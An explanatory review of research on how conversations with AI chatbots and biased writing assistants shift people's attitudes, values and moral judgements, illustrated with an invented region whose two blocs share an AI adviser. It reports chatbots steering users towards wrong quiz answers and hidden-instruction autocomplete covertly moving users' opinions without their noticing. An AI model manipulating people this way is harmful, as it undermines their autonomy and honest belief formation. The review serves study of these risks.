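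Other results also suggest that changing attitudes and getting signatures are separate effects. Telling a model to give facts about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes but the worst way to get signatures. Attitudes changed most in the conditions where people said they had learned a lot, but reported learning did not predict signing. The AI mostly changed the attitudes of people who did not already support the cause, and mostly got signatures from people who did.

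The blocs could therefore misread the evidence in either direction. If growth petitions in one bloc collected 200 more signatures after the assistant arrived, the assistant might have mobilised members who already favoured growth without changing their values. A survey could also record a real shift towards growth that never affected how anyone acted.

### From the trial to ordinary life

These trials show that conversations with an AI can change people's attitudes. Using their figures to judge the bloc requires more assumptions, several of which are doubtful.

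Researchers in the trials told the models to persuade, but the blocs asked their assistant for advice on land use. An assistant that lays out the options for both sides will probably move people less than one told to persuade them, though it might still favor one side. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which ordinary chats with chatbots shifted people's political views. But the 13-point figure was measured with models acting as advocates, so the other bloc would have to show that the assistant had acted as one before applying that figure.

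Participants also received money to pay attention. Someone at home can close the chat when an AI starts arguing about reservoirs, and most people never ask an AI about them. The effect on a whole group depends on how many people have such a conversation and how much it changes each of them. If 30% of the bloc had one conversation with an AI trying hard to persuade them, average agreement with growth would be about 0.3 × 1.9 ≈ 0.6 points higher ten months later, assuming that users did not pass the arguments on.

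Participants also had no second adviser making the opposite case, though they could object themselves. In the invented region, the conservation bloc has its own newsletters and may have its own AI. If two campaigns were equally persuasive, their effects on the average would largely cancel out. A trial with a single persuader therefore measures how far one side can move people, but not where they would end up if both sides were trying to persuade them.

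The trials measured people's attitudes to particular policies rather than their values. Finding out whether conversations with AI also change people's deeper values or moral judgements requires experiments that measure those directly.

### Do the trials overstate or understate the danger?

Researchers who think the trials overstate the danger mostly point to reach. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, combined two survey experiments with a simulation of a real campaign. They distinguish between getting a message to voters and getting voters to accept it. Chatbots do well at the second, but campaigns can reach large numbers of people much more easily by traditional means. The team concluded that chatbots probably posed no substantial threat to democracies at the time, though the risk would grow as more people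 used them. Ben Tappin, a co-author of all three Hackenburg papers, argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* (2025) that research on persuasion has paid too little attention to how many people a message reaches.

The advantage of conversation itself is also in doubt. *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) reports on research in which longer conversations with AI and customised messages were no more persuasive than one basic argument. This contradicts the 41% and 52% gains in the 2025 trials. If it holds more widely, a chatbot has little advantage over a leaflet, which campaigns can already deliver to every house. But the 2025 trials are the largest of their kind and found the gain with two different models.

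The trials may understate the danger because they usually test one short conversation per issue. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, and a bloc member might consult hers a hundred times in two years. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) describes a common assumption that the effect of a single exposure to partisan media fades quickly, while the effects of many exposures add up. If that is true of AI, the 2-point shift that remains after one conversation is a poor guide to the effect of two years of use.

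But people may also learn to resist. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Liu, Salvi and colleagues had people take a ten-question quiz while either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human with a financial incentive tried to steer their answers. When steering towards wrong answers, Claude succeeded 46% of the time and the humans 35%. Claude's persuasiveness faded over repeated interactions, whereas the humans' did not. People can discover that they were misled about a quiz answer, but a bloc member who hears a false claim about the cost of a reservoir may never find out.

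Those who worry more also expect AI to reach people without waiting for them to start a conversation. Political campaigns reportedly already use AI to exchange text messages with voters, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that labelling a message as AI-generated has not made it less persuasive in experiments. Trials that measure only attitudes may also miss people whom AI prompts to act on views they already hold. But the same researchers acknowledge that people's existing attitudes and limited attention have long made it hard to change opinion on a large scale, and that AI does not obviously remove these obstacles.

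The evidence on how persuasive a conversation can be has become more worrying. The 2025 team found that chatbots were about as persuasive as campaign adverts. Three members of that team, Chen, Kalla and Le, tested newer models for their 2026 benchmark and found them more persuasive than the adverts. They now describe the models as a potential threat to democratic societies. However, the benchmark again paid people to take part, so it doesn't answer the 2025 argument about reach.

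## Experiments that measured values and moral judgements

In 2026 three teams published experiments that measured people's values or moral judgements directly, and their results differ on how long the effects of AI last. In one experiment, a shift in values disappeared within minutes. In another, a change in moral judgements was larger after two weeks than on the day of the conversation. The teams compared AI with different things and asked different questions afterwards, which probably explains much of the difference.

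### Scoring a person's values

Many psychologists measure values with questionnaires that draw on the work of Shalom Schwartz, who proposed that people in nearly all cultures recognise the same basic values but rank them differently. *Human values, civic participation, and wellbeing* lists ten, including achievement (personal success that meets social standards), power, security, tradition and benevolence (concern for the wellbeing of people one has contact with). Schwartz arranged the values in a circle, with compatible values such as achievement and power next to each other and conflicting values on opposite sides. The circle divides into four groups: openness to change, self-enhancement (achievement and power), conservation (security, conformity and tradition) and self-transcendence (concern for other people). Openness and self-enhancement mostly concern a person's own interests, while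 conservation and self-transcendence concern relations with others.

Rahman and colleagues used a values questionnaire with 57 short portraits of people. Participants rate how much each portrait resembles them, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). To measure everyone three times without showing anyone the same portrait twice, the team split the questionnaire into three sets of 19. In a test on 100 people, scores from each set correlated with scores from the full questionnaire at 0.88 to 0.97. Average scores still differed by up to 0.37 points between sets, about as much as the effects the team later found, so they varied the order of the sets across participants and adjusted for the differences.

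Their main outcome is a personal-versus-social score:

(4·OC + 3·SE) / 7 − (5·CO + 5·ST) / 10.

Each letter stands for a person's average rating of the portraits in one group: openness to change, self-enhancement, conservation or self-transcendence. Each weight is the number of portraits in that group. Suppose Marta averages 4.5 for openness, 3.8 for self-enhancement, 4.2 for conservation and 5.0 for self-transcendence. Her weighted average is 4.2 for the two personal groups (openness and self-enhancement) and 4.6 for the two social groups, so her score is 4.2 − 4.6 = −0.4 and she leans towards the social side. Adding one point to three of her seven personal ratings would raise the score by 3/7, or about 0.43, to just above zero.

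Some people give high ratings to everything, so the team also subtracted each person's average rating from their group scores. This doesn't change the result of the formula above, because it lowers both halves equally, but it does change the four separate group scores. Marta's self-transcendence can appear to fall just because she rated everything else higher.

### Chatbots that took no side

The 200 participants each completed three rounds in a session of about half an hour. In each round, they read a real dilemma from Reddit, wrote advice for the person facing it and then rated a set of portraits. Every dilemma involved a conflict between someone's own interests and their ties to others. In one, an 18-year-old wants to become a personal trainer, but his stepfather wants him to study law to protect the family's reputation.

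AI appeared only in the second round. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each talked to 50 people, and another 50 read a fixed text that set out the considerations already present in the dilemma. The researchers told the chatbots to act as a "thinking partner" and never to recommend a choice or promote a value. They then calculated

effect = (chatbot group's change since round one) − (text group's change since round one).

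Economists call this calculation difference-in-differences. It removes any gap between the groups at the start, as well as any drift that both groups share.

Right after the conversations, the chatbots raised the personal-versus-social score by 0.43 points (ChatGPT), 0.38 (Claude) and 0.31 (Gemini) relative to the text. Dividing these figures by the standard deviation of the first-round scores gives 0.51, 0.46 and 0.37. This ratio, called d, lets researchers compare effects measured on different scales. With a d of 0.5, the average person in one group scores higher than about 69% of the other group. Nearly all of the shift came from self-enhancement. Self-transcendence seemed to fall, but people's actual ratings of those portraits hardly changed, so they did not report caring much less about others.

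In the third round, nobody used AI. Everyone spent about six minutes giving advice on a new dilemma and rating new portraits. The gaps between the chatbot groups and the text group were now between −0.06 and +0.08 points, and none was distinguishable from zero.

Between the second and third questionnaires, the chatbot groups' scores fell by 0.20 to 0.27 points but stayed above where they had started, while the text control group's score kept rising, by 0.11 points. About a third of the narrowing of the gap between the groups therefore came from the control group's rise. Researchers who had followed only the chatbot users might have reported a lasting effect. Giving advice and answering questions about values may itself raise the score a little, as Kanwal and Tran's argument about asking people for their preferences would predict.

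The chatbots weren't told to favour personal interests, yet all three moved people in nearly the same direction. Rahman and colleagues suspect that this reflects the individualism of the Western societies whose values commercial models tend to express. That is plausible, but the experiment can't test it because it didn't include a chatbot with different values. Chatbot users also spent 12 to 14 minutes on the second round, while readers spent 9. A few extra minutes of thinking about someone's career might have had the same effect.

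The evidence that the shift disappeared is also weaker than it looks. With 50 people in each group, the trial had a good chance of detecting a gap between two chatbots only if the gap was at least about 0.37 points, and the comparisons with the text group are about as imprecise. The trial would probably have missed an effect of 0.15 points, which is between a third and a half of the original.

### Chatbots with a moral theory

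Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to build two chatbots that took sides. The "rule-based" chatbot argued from deontology, which holds that people must follow moral rules even when breaking them would produce better results. The "outcome-based" chatbot argued from utilitarianism, which judges acts by their effect on overall wellbeing.

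Participants judged 20 dilemmas about harmful acts. In ten of them the act would do more good than harm, so the two theories conflict. In the other ten the benefit is too small to justify the harm, so both theories reject the act. Let K be the share of conflicting cases in which a person rejects the harm, and C the share of clear cases. The method, which Lyu and colleagues took from the psychologists Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski, then gives two scores:

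outcome score U = C − K

rule score D = K / (1 − U).

The outcome score measures how far a person's answers respond to the size of the benefit. The rule score estimates how often the person rejects harm when outcomes don't decide the answer. Someone who rejects the harm in 9 of 10 clear cases and 6 of 10 conflicting ones has an outcome score of 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and a rule score of 0.6 / (1 − 0.3) ≈ 0.86. A person who always goes by outcomes has an outcome score of 1, which makes the rule score formula divide by zero, so the team had to exclude these people.

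In the first study, 124 people answered the dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each one with one of the two chatbots, chosen at random, and judged it again. Two weeks after that, they answered alone once more. The table gives their average scores, which the researchers rescaled so that the overall average is about zero.

| Score and chatbot | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
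| Rule score, rule-based chatbot | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Rule score, outcome-based chatbot | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Outcome score, rule-based chatbot | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Outcome score, outcome-based chatbot | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Right after the conversations, the two groups differed by d = 0.90 on the rule score and 0.98 on the outcome score. Two weeks later the differences were 0.53 and 0.73, or 59% and 74% of their original size. Lyu and colleagues describe the decay as slight, which fits the outcome score better than the rule score. The results exclude about a fifth of the people they recruited, who did not complete all three stages.

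Everyone in this study talked to an AI, so the differences between the groups show the effect of using one chatbot rather than the other, not the effect of using a chatbot at all. Still, each group can serve as a rough control for the other. The table shows that the rule score hardly changed among people who used the outcome-based chatbot, which suggests that seeing the same dilemmas again doesn't raise it. But this evidence is weak, because repetition may have raised the score while the chatbot lowered it.

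In the second study, Lyu and colleagues randomly divided 274 Americans between the two chatbots and a control group that answered the dilemmas without AI. They measured nobody beforehand and relied on random assignment to make the groups alike. The average outcome score was 0.62 with the outcome-based chatbot, 0.01 without AI and −0.59 with the rule-based one. Each chatbot therefore moved people by about 0.6 points compared with no AI (d = 0.67 and −0.75), but the gap between the two chatbots was 1.21. Comparing only the two chatbots would have made the effect look twice as large as either one's own influence. On the rule score, the rule-based chatbot raised the average well above the control group's (d = 0.77), while the outcome-based one had no detectable effect.

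The control group had no conversation, so it can't show how much of the effect came from simply discussing a dilemma at length. But discussion alone can't explain the whole result, because the two chatbots moved the outcome score in opposite directions.

### From dilemmas to policies

Participants in the second study then rated 11 policies as if their local government were considering them. The policies included full freedom of choice on abortion, mandatory vaccination, a ban on private gun ownership and the use of torture on terrorists. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with each policy and how likely they were to vote for it. The chatbots had discussed the dilemmas but not these policies.

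Lyu and colleagues report that the rule-based chatbot, by raising people's rule scores, lowered their agreement with ten of the policies and their willingness to vote for all 11. The estimated reductions in agreement ranged from about 0.2 points to 0.52 points (for abortion) and affected causes of both the left and the right. The researchers suggest that people who think in terms of rules worry more about doing wrong than about failing to do good, and so hesitate to endorse any new policy. They found no such effects for the outcome-based chatbot, perhaps because two people who both judge by outcomes can still expect different results from the same law.

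These figures are indirect effects, each the product of two numbers. The rule-based chatbot raised the rule score by 0.63 points compared with the control group. The result for abortion implies that, among people in the same group, those whose rule score was one point higher agreed with the policy about 0.8 points less (0.63 × −0.8 ≈ −0.5). Random assignment lets us read the first number as an effect of the chatbot, but the second is only an association. Religious people, for example, might have higher rule scores and also oppose abortion for reasons that a chatbot doesn't change. Raising someone's rule score would then affect their view of abortion less than the multiplication suggests. Comparing the groups' policy ratings directly would avoid this problem, but the paper's main policy results are the indirect effects.

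The team collected policy ratings only once, in the same session as the conversations. The two-week results come from the first study, which did not include policies, so the findings on persistence and on politics come from different people.

### A chatbot that argued against the first answer

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found the most durable effect, in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. They recruited 53 young adults at the University of Hong Kong, who rated eight situations from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral), such as a manager promoting a relative despite her poor performance. After rating a situation, participants chatted with an AI for five minutes and then rated it again. The AI tried to change the participant's judgement of four of the situations. For the other four, it made small talk, such as asking whether the participant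 preferred cats or dogs. The study therefore compared deliberate persuasion with irrelevant conversation in the same people. Two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all eight situations again.

If a participant's first rating was above 5, the chatbot argued for a more lenient view, and if it was below 5, for a stricter one. At exactly 5, the chatbot picked a direction at random. Of the 47 people who returned, 26 had experienced the stricter version.

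| Conversation | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI argued for a stricter view (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| AI argued for a more lenient view (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Small talk (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Teng and colleagues conclude that the effects lasted and, by their measure of effect size, strengthened. They contrast this with conformity research, in which the influence of other people's opinions faded within about three days. But people whose first answers are unusually high or low tend to give less extreme answers later even if nobody tries to persuade them.

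### How extreme answers drift back without persuasion

An unusually high or low measurement is often partly due to chance, and the chance part usually isn't there the next time, so the next measurement tends to be closer to the average. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* traces the idea to Francis Galton, who noticed over a century ago that very tall parents tend to have children shorter than themselves.

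Suppose 300 people share the same settled view of the manager, a 5 on the scale, but their answers vary with their mood and which detail catches their attention. On any given day, a third answer 3, a third answer 5 and a third answer 7. Two weeks after the first survey, the 100 people who first answered 3 again split evenly between 3, 5 and 7, so their average has risen 2 points to 5. The average of the 100 who first answered 7 has fallen 2 points to 5. Nobody has changed their mind, but if a chatbot had argued with both groups in between, it would seem to have moved each group 2 points in the direction it argued for.

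An ordinary control group doesn't reveal the problem. If the 300 people had made small talk instead, their average would have been 5 on both days, because the rises and falls would have cancelled out. The average of Teng and colleagues' control ratings was also close to the middle of the scale and hardly changed. Their summary measure of persuasion has the same weakness. For ratings that the chatbot argued about, it counts any movement in the chatbot's direction as positive, including drift towards the middle. For the small-talk ratings, it counts rises as positive and falls as negative, so drift in the two directions cancels out.

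Yu and Chen (2015), in *The need to control for regression to the mean in social psychology*, showed that without this control, a study can find an effect that isn't there. Thirteen students rated the attractiveness of 280 faces. After each rating, the researchers told them that the screen was showing other students' average rating, but that they wouldn't be able to see it. A computer secretly labelled each face as one that the group had rated higher than, lower than or the same as the student had. Half an hour later, the students rated the faces again, and a standard analysis found that their ratings had moved towards the group average they never saw. The effect disappeared when Yu and Chen compared faces with similar first ratings, and also when they adjusted for the first rating.

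Teng and colleagues checked for this risk in a supplement. They split the small-talk ratings into those that began above 5 and those that began below 5, and compared each set with the ratings from persuasive conversations that began on the same side. During the five-minute conversations, the small-talk ratings did not change reliably in either set, while the ratings from persuasive conversations did. The immediate effect therefore seems to be real. People probably remember what they answered five minutes ago, so their ratings are unlikely to drift much in that time.

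The results for the following two weeks are harder to interpret. Small-talk ratings that began above 5 fell, which the team attributes to regression to the mean. Those that began below 5 rose slightly, though the rise may have been due to chance. The persuaded ratings stayed about the same, and the researchers took this as evidence that persuasion lasted regardless of regression. But the small-talk ratings were moving towards the persuaded ones, so the gap between them was narrowing. For example, if persuaded ratings went from 7.5 to 7.0 and stayed there, while small-talk ratings stayed at 7.5 during the session and then drifted down to 7.2, the effect would have shrunk from 0.5 points to 0.2. If the persuasion had lasted in full, the persuaded ratings should have drifted down as well. Their stability suggests that some of the persuasion wore off and that regression to the mean offset the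 loss.

The most informative test would compare persuaded people with controls who started at a similar level, looking at how much each group's ratings changed between the first rating and the two-week rating. The supplement reports separate tests for each interval but not this comparison.

*How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022) gives some idea of how much moral judgements drift without any persuasion. In the study, 288 people rated the same six dilemmas twice, about a week apart, and the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.66. If the spread of ratings is the same both times, ratings that start a given distance from the average should, on average, end up 66% as far from it. Participants in the Hong Kong study gave an average first rating of about 6.

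- A rating of 3.2 would drift up to about 6 − 0.66 × 2.8 ≈ 4.2, a rise of 1.0 points. The observed rise was 1.5.
- A rating of 7.5 would drift down to about 6 + 0.66 × 1.5 ≈ 7.0, a fall of 0.5 points. The observed fall was 0.7.

By this calculation, persuasion accounts for about 0.5 and 0.2 points after two weeks, or roughly 40% of the immediate effect. The estimate is rough because the correlation comes from different dilemmas, a shorter interval and a mostly British sample. Still, an effect that fades by more than half over two weeks would be much less surprising than one that grows.

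### How far answers reveal values

In Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study, 49% of the ratings changed over one week in which nobody tried to influence the participants, and 14% crossed the midpoint of the scale, from approving of an act to disapproving of it or the reverse. When the researchers asked a third time, people who had changed their answer once were more likely to change it again. Few of the changes came from people who reported changing their minds after thinking about or discussing the dilemmas. These results raise the question of what people's answers in any of these experiments reveal.

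One explanation is that people don't take imaginary dilemmas seriously and answer carelessly. Another is that their moral judgements waver, so a single answer is a poor guide to their values. Either way, if Marta called an act wrong before a conversation with an AI and acceptable a week after it, the switch would be weak evidence that the AI had changed her mind, since about one rating in seven switches sides anyway. Averages over many people are more reliable, because random switches in opposite directions mostly cancel out. If a group wasn't chosen for its extreme answers, its average can stay the same even when 14% of people switch sides.

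People's other answers can help to show whether a deeper value has changed. Someone who had become stricter about favouritism might also want a harsher penalty for the manager. Teng and colleagues asked how much punishment each person in the situations deserved, and the persuasion had a small effect on those ratings right after the conversations. Two weeks later, the ratings did not differ overall from the small-talk ratings. They were higher where the chatbot had argued for a stricter view, but showed no reliable change where it had argued for leniency. Teng and colleagues point out that they had instructed the chatbot to target immorality, which is a different judgement from punishment. Even so, the results look more like changed opinions about eight situations than a general change in moral outlook.

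Rahman and colleagues' questionnaire comes closer to measuring values, because its portraits describe a person's general priorities rather than a particular dilemma. But the team did not score which side participants took in their written advice, so it is unknown whether people who reported more personal priorities also gave more self-interested advice.

### Why the studies disagree about persistence

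| Study | What the researchers compared | What they measured later | Share of the immediate effect that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Neutral chatbots with a fixed AI text | New portraits after a new dilemma, minutes later | None detected |
| Lyu and colleagues, first study | A rule-based chatbot with an outcome-based one | The same 20 dilemmas, two weeks later | 59% and 74% |
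| Teng and colleagues | A persuasive chatbot with small talk | The same eight situations, two weeks later | Over 100%, or perhaps 40% after allowing for regression |

The chatbots' instructions probably explain some of the disagreement. Lyu's and Teng's chatbots argued for a moral position, while Rahman's helped people think without recommending anything. An argument gives people a reason they can remember and reuse, whereas a neutral conversation may only bring certain considerations to mind for a while. Older research on deliberate attempts to change values supports this explanation. *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* (Russo, Danioni and colleagues, 2022) reviews such experiments and describes values as relatively stable but not fixed. Rahman and colleagues cite one in which a 30-minute exercise to make people care more about others still had a detectable effect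 on their value questionnaire scores four weeks later.

At follow-up, the studies by Lyu and Teng gave people the same dilemmas again, so people could repeat verdicts they remembered. Lyu and colleagues chose a two-week gap partly to reduce this risk, but only new dilemmas could show whether people had adopted a principle or just remembered 20 answers. Rahman and colleagues used new dilemmas and new portraits, which is a harder test of persistence. A verdict on one act is also more like an attitude than a value, and a person can keep a new verdict without reordering their general priorities.

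The results may disagree less than they appear to, because the samples were small. Rahman's trial could have missed a modest lasting effect. Small studies like Teng's usually detect only large effects, so the effects they report tend to be overestimates. All three sets of results would be fairly easy to explain if roughly a third or a half of the effect remained after two weeks for directed arguments, and less for neutral conversations.

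A single trial could test these explanations together. Researchers could randomly assign people to a chatbot that argues for a position, a neutral chatbot or no AI, and give everyone a mixture of old and new dilemmas two weeks later. They would also need to compare people whose first answers were similar. The neutral chatbot would be the most relevant to the two blocs, whose assistant gives advice. Rahman's results suggest that one neutral conversation might influence members' answers to a survey they fill in immediately afterwards, but give little reason to expect a shift that lasts for months. Neither the three experiments nor the persuasion trials tested years of regular use.

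## Biased writing assistants: do people notice what changed them?

The two blocs can't run a randomised trial two years later, but they could ask members such as Marta what changed their minds, which would take little time or money. The answers may be unreliable, because Teng and colleagues' participants found the chatbot that argued with them no more likeable or convincing than the one that made small talk. Researchers can test this kind of self-report in an experiment, using random assignment to measure how much an AI changed a group's views and comparing that with what people in the group believe happened to them.

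Much of this testing has used writing assistants, which suggest how to continue a sentence while someone is typing it.

### An assistant that takes sides

Earlier research had found that biased suggestions could change what people wrote in film and restaurant reviews. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, tested whether such suggestions could also change writers' views on a public issue. Each of 1,506 US adults wrote at least five sentences for an imitation Reddit discussion about whether social media is good for society. The researchers randomly assigned them to write alone, with an assistant that suggested text in favor of social media, or with one that suggested text against it. About a second and a half after a writer paused, the assistant began to display a suggestion in grey. The writer could accept it word by word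 with the tab key, ignore it or ask for another.

The assistants ran on OpenAI's GPT-3, and their slant came from an instruction that the writers never saw. In early tests the model began to side with writers who argued firmly against its slant, so the team inserted a second hidden instruction just before each writer's latest sentence.

Independent judges then rated the opinion in every sentence. Writers with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. People wrote most of their sentences themselves, with 63% containing no text accepted from the assistant and only 11.5% coming entirely from it. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group (d = 0.22).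 The critical assistant moved opinions the other way by about as much (d = 0.19).

### What the writers noticed

Jakesch and colleagues asked the writers whether the suggestions had been balanced. They had not been, since the judges found that 86% of the complete sentences the model suggested took the intended side. Only 10% of the writers who agreed with the assistant noticed the imbalance, compared with 30% of those who disagreed. More than half of those who disagreed still called the suggestions balanced and reasonable.

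The team also asked whether the assistant had "inspired or changed" the writer's thinking and argument. About 34% of the writers who shared the assistant's view said it had, as did 20% of those who didn't. These figures can't show that everyone else was mistaken. The assistant that favoured social media raised the share of writers who approved of it by 10 points, which it could have done by changing the answers of one person in ten. The other nine would then have been right to say that it hadn't changed their minds.

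To show that particular people misjudge whether they were influenced, researchers would need to know whether those who report being influenced are the ones who changed. Rahman and colleagues tested something close to this in their experiment on value priorities and found that people's ratings of the chatbots did not predict how far their values shifted.

In the 2023 experiment, the assistants also affected what people remembered believing. The team didn't ask for people's opinions beforehand, because stating an opinion can commit someone to it. They asked at the end what each person had believed before the task. Random assignment should have made the groups' earlier opinions alike on average, so their recollections should have matched too, but the assistants shifted them by 14% of a standard deviation. If, as seems likely, people remembered their earlier opinions as closer to the assistant's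 than they were, some of those it converted would have been counted as having agreed with it all along.

This would also hide most of the change from anyone who relied on memory. Opinions moved by about 0.2 standard deviations and recollections by 0.14, so comparing people's current opinions with the ones they remember would show a shift of only about 0.06. This figure is rough because the two questions may not be strictly comparable. If the bloc's members misremembered in the same proportion, about 48% would now say they had put growth first from the start. In the survey taken on the day of the agreement, 40% did, so a 12-point change would look like one of about 4 points.

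### Do warnings help?

Jakesch also worked on two follow-up experiments led by Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University, which *Science Advances* published in March 2026. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in education for the first experiment. Some wrote alone, some wrote with an assistant that favoured testing, and some read a list of the AI's arguments before writing without suggestions. On a five-point scale, those who used the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its side than those who wrote alone. The assistant also moved people more than the list did, so the arguments alone can't explain the whole effect. This may be partly because people can easily skim a list but find it hard to ignore a sentence that keeps appearing at the cursor.

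In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks before the writing task, so the study did not have to rely on their memory of earlier views. They then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Attitudes again moved towards the assistant's side, while the control group's did not change. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, roughly three-quarters of the people who received suggestions called them reasonable and balanced, and most denied that the assistant had influenced them.

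The team told some participants that the assistant was biased before they started writing, and told others straight after they finished. Neither reduced the shift. "Nothing helped," Mor Naaman, a member of the team, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*. The study could have missed a small benefit, because its 1,097 participants were spread over four topics and several conditions. Still, the result is a reason to doubt members of the bloc if they say, as they might well, that they knew the assistant leaned towards growth and allowed for it. It also suggests that telling Marta today what the assistant did would not restore her earlier view.

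People may choose to keep AI-assisted text even when they know how it misrepresents them. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 2,939 people write paragraphs of political opinion with and without AI help. Readers who didn't know which paragraphs were AI-assisted took the writers of those paragraphs to be more opinionated, more competent and from more privileged groups. The writers objected to many of these distortions but still preferred the AI-assisted text, even after the researchers had pointed the distortions out.

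### Learning your opinion from your own essay

One explanation for the shift is the psychologist Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, which holds that people without a firm attitude infer what they think from what they have done. Suppose Marta has no settled view on the reservoir and writes to the local paper about it. She types "The reservoir would" and stops to think. The assistant suggests "bring jobs to the valley". It seems reasonable, so she keeps it and adds her own sentence about her unemployed nephew. A week later, she takes a survey about the reservoir. She remembers writing a letter in favour of it, concludes that she must support it, and says so.

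If this is what happens, the process that changes Marta's view also hides the cause. When someone asks her why she supports the reservoir, she will sincerely mention jobs and her nephew, but not the assistant.

Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments were not designed to identify the mechanism, and suggested two possible explanations. People may feel uneasy about having written something they don't believe and adjust the belief to fit, or the essay may leave one side's arguments freshest in their minds. The second effect should fade quickly, much as the value priorities in Rahman's experiment did. The 2026 experiments measured only short-term effects, and Jakesch and colleagues expected the shift in their own work to be temporary.

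In the first 2026 experiment, about 30% of the people with the assistant accepted none of its words, and Dolan reports that their attitudes shifted too. This seems hard to reconcile with theories that people are swayed by their own writing. But it is weaker evidence than the main result, because these people selected themselves into this group by refusing every suggestion.

Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, offer a way to reconcile the two. They reanalysed 1,291 writing sessions from the 2023 experiment and sorted the text and the suggestions into 20 topics. Seeing suggestions on a topic strongly predicted that the writer would cover it, even after the team accounted for suggested text the writer had accepted. A writer can reject every suggestion about cyberbullying and still write their own paragraph about it. But a writing assistant also continues what a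 person has begun, so someone who already intended to write about cyberbullying would have seen more suggestions about it. The correlation probably includes some influence in each direction.

The same team interviewed 19 people right after they had written with a biased assistant, while playing back a recording of the session. Most felt in control because they could always reject or change a suggestion. One had resorted to typing fast enough to stop suggestions from appearing. While watching the recording, several could point to where their argument changed direction. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted criticisms because they "weren't wrong". Another saw that the essay had moved away from a neutral position and was happy with that.

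These interviews are the most encouraging evidence that asking people can help. A writer with a record of the session can often say which suggestion came first and what they did with it. Nineteen interviews can't show how often such accounts are right, and someone watching a replay may make up a plausible story. Jakesch, Bhat and Naaman worked on all three co-writing studies, so it would help if an unconnected team confirmed the findings.

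### Reading 1.5 million conversations

The replay worked because software had recorded every keystroke. Companies that run chatbots hold similar records of their users' conversations, far more than any interviewer could collect. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Anthropic's Claude during one week in December 2025, looking for situations in which an assistant could distort someone's beliefs, value judgements or actions. In one of their examples, which could have come from the blocs' region, someone is deciding whether to back a development that would clear a forest, and an AI pushes them, without their realising it, into ranking economic needs above the environment.

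To protect privacy, the team had AI models read the conversations. A small Claude model first discarded irrelevant ones, such as purely technical requests. A larger one then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on each kind of distortion. For value judgements, "none" meant the assistant helped users clarify their own values, and "severe" meant users systematically handed their moral judgements over to it. More than 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale.

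Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe risks to value judgements and actions were rarer, but each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. About 40% of use was for software development, where problems were very uncommon, so averages over all conversations understate the risk where values are at stake. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and 5% of those on society and culture.

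These ratings describe the *potential* for distortion. The team also looked for signs that it had happened, such as a user regretting sending a message the AI had drafted. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, of distorted actions in 0.018%, and of distorted value judgements in none. They warn against reading the last result as evidence that no distortion occurred. The method can only catch people who recognise the harm and say so in the same conversation. Most people in the co-writing experiments denied any influence, so we should expect a count of roughly zero whether or not Claude was changing people's values.

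User ratings are also a poor warning sign. In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got more approval than average, as did those in which a user had apparently come to hold a false belief.

In that sample, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June, soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the rise to the new models, because it took several months, whereas a new model arrives all at once. Users may have grown more willing to confide in Claude, or a different set of people may have started to leave ratings. Without a group of users who kept the old models over the same months, researchers can't use the records to tell these explanations apart.

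### What the blocs could learn from their logs

Logs record the order of events, which can rule out an assistant as the cause of a particular change. If Marta told the assistant in their first conversation that she had already come to support growth, it did not cause that change. Logs can also set an upper limit on the assistant's direct effect across a group. Suppose only 50 of the bloc's 1,000 members ever had a conversation with the assistant that could have affected their view of growth. Each of them can add at most one supporter, so the assistant's direct effect can't be more than 5 of the 12 points, whatever would have happened without it. Deciding which conversations to count is hard, since Rahman's chatbots moved people towards personal values while discussing strangers' dilemmas.

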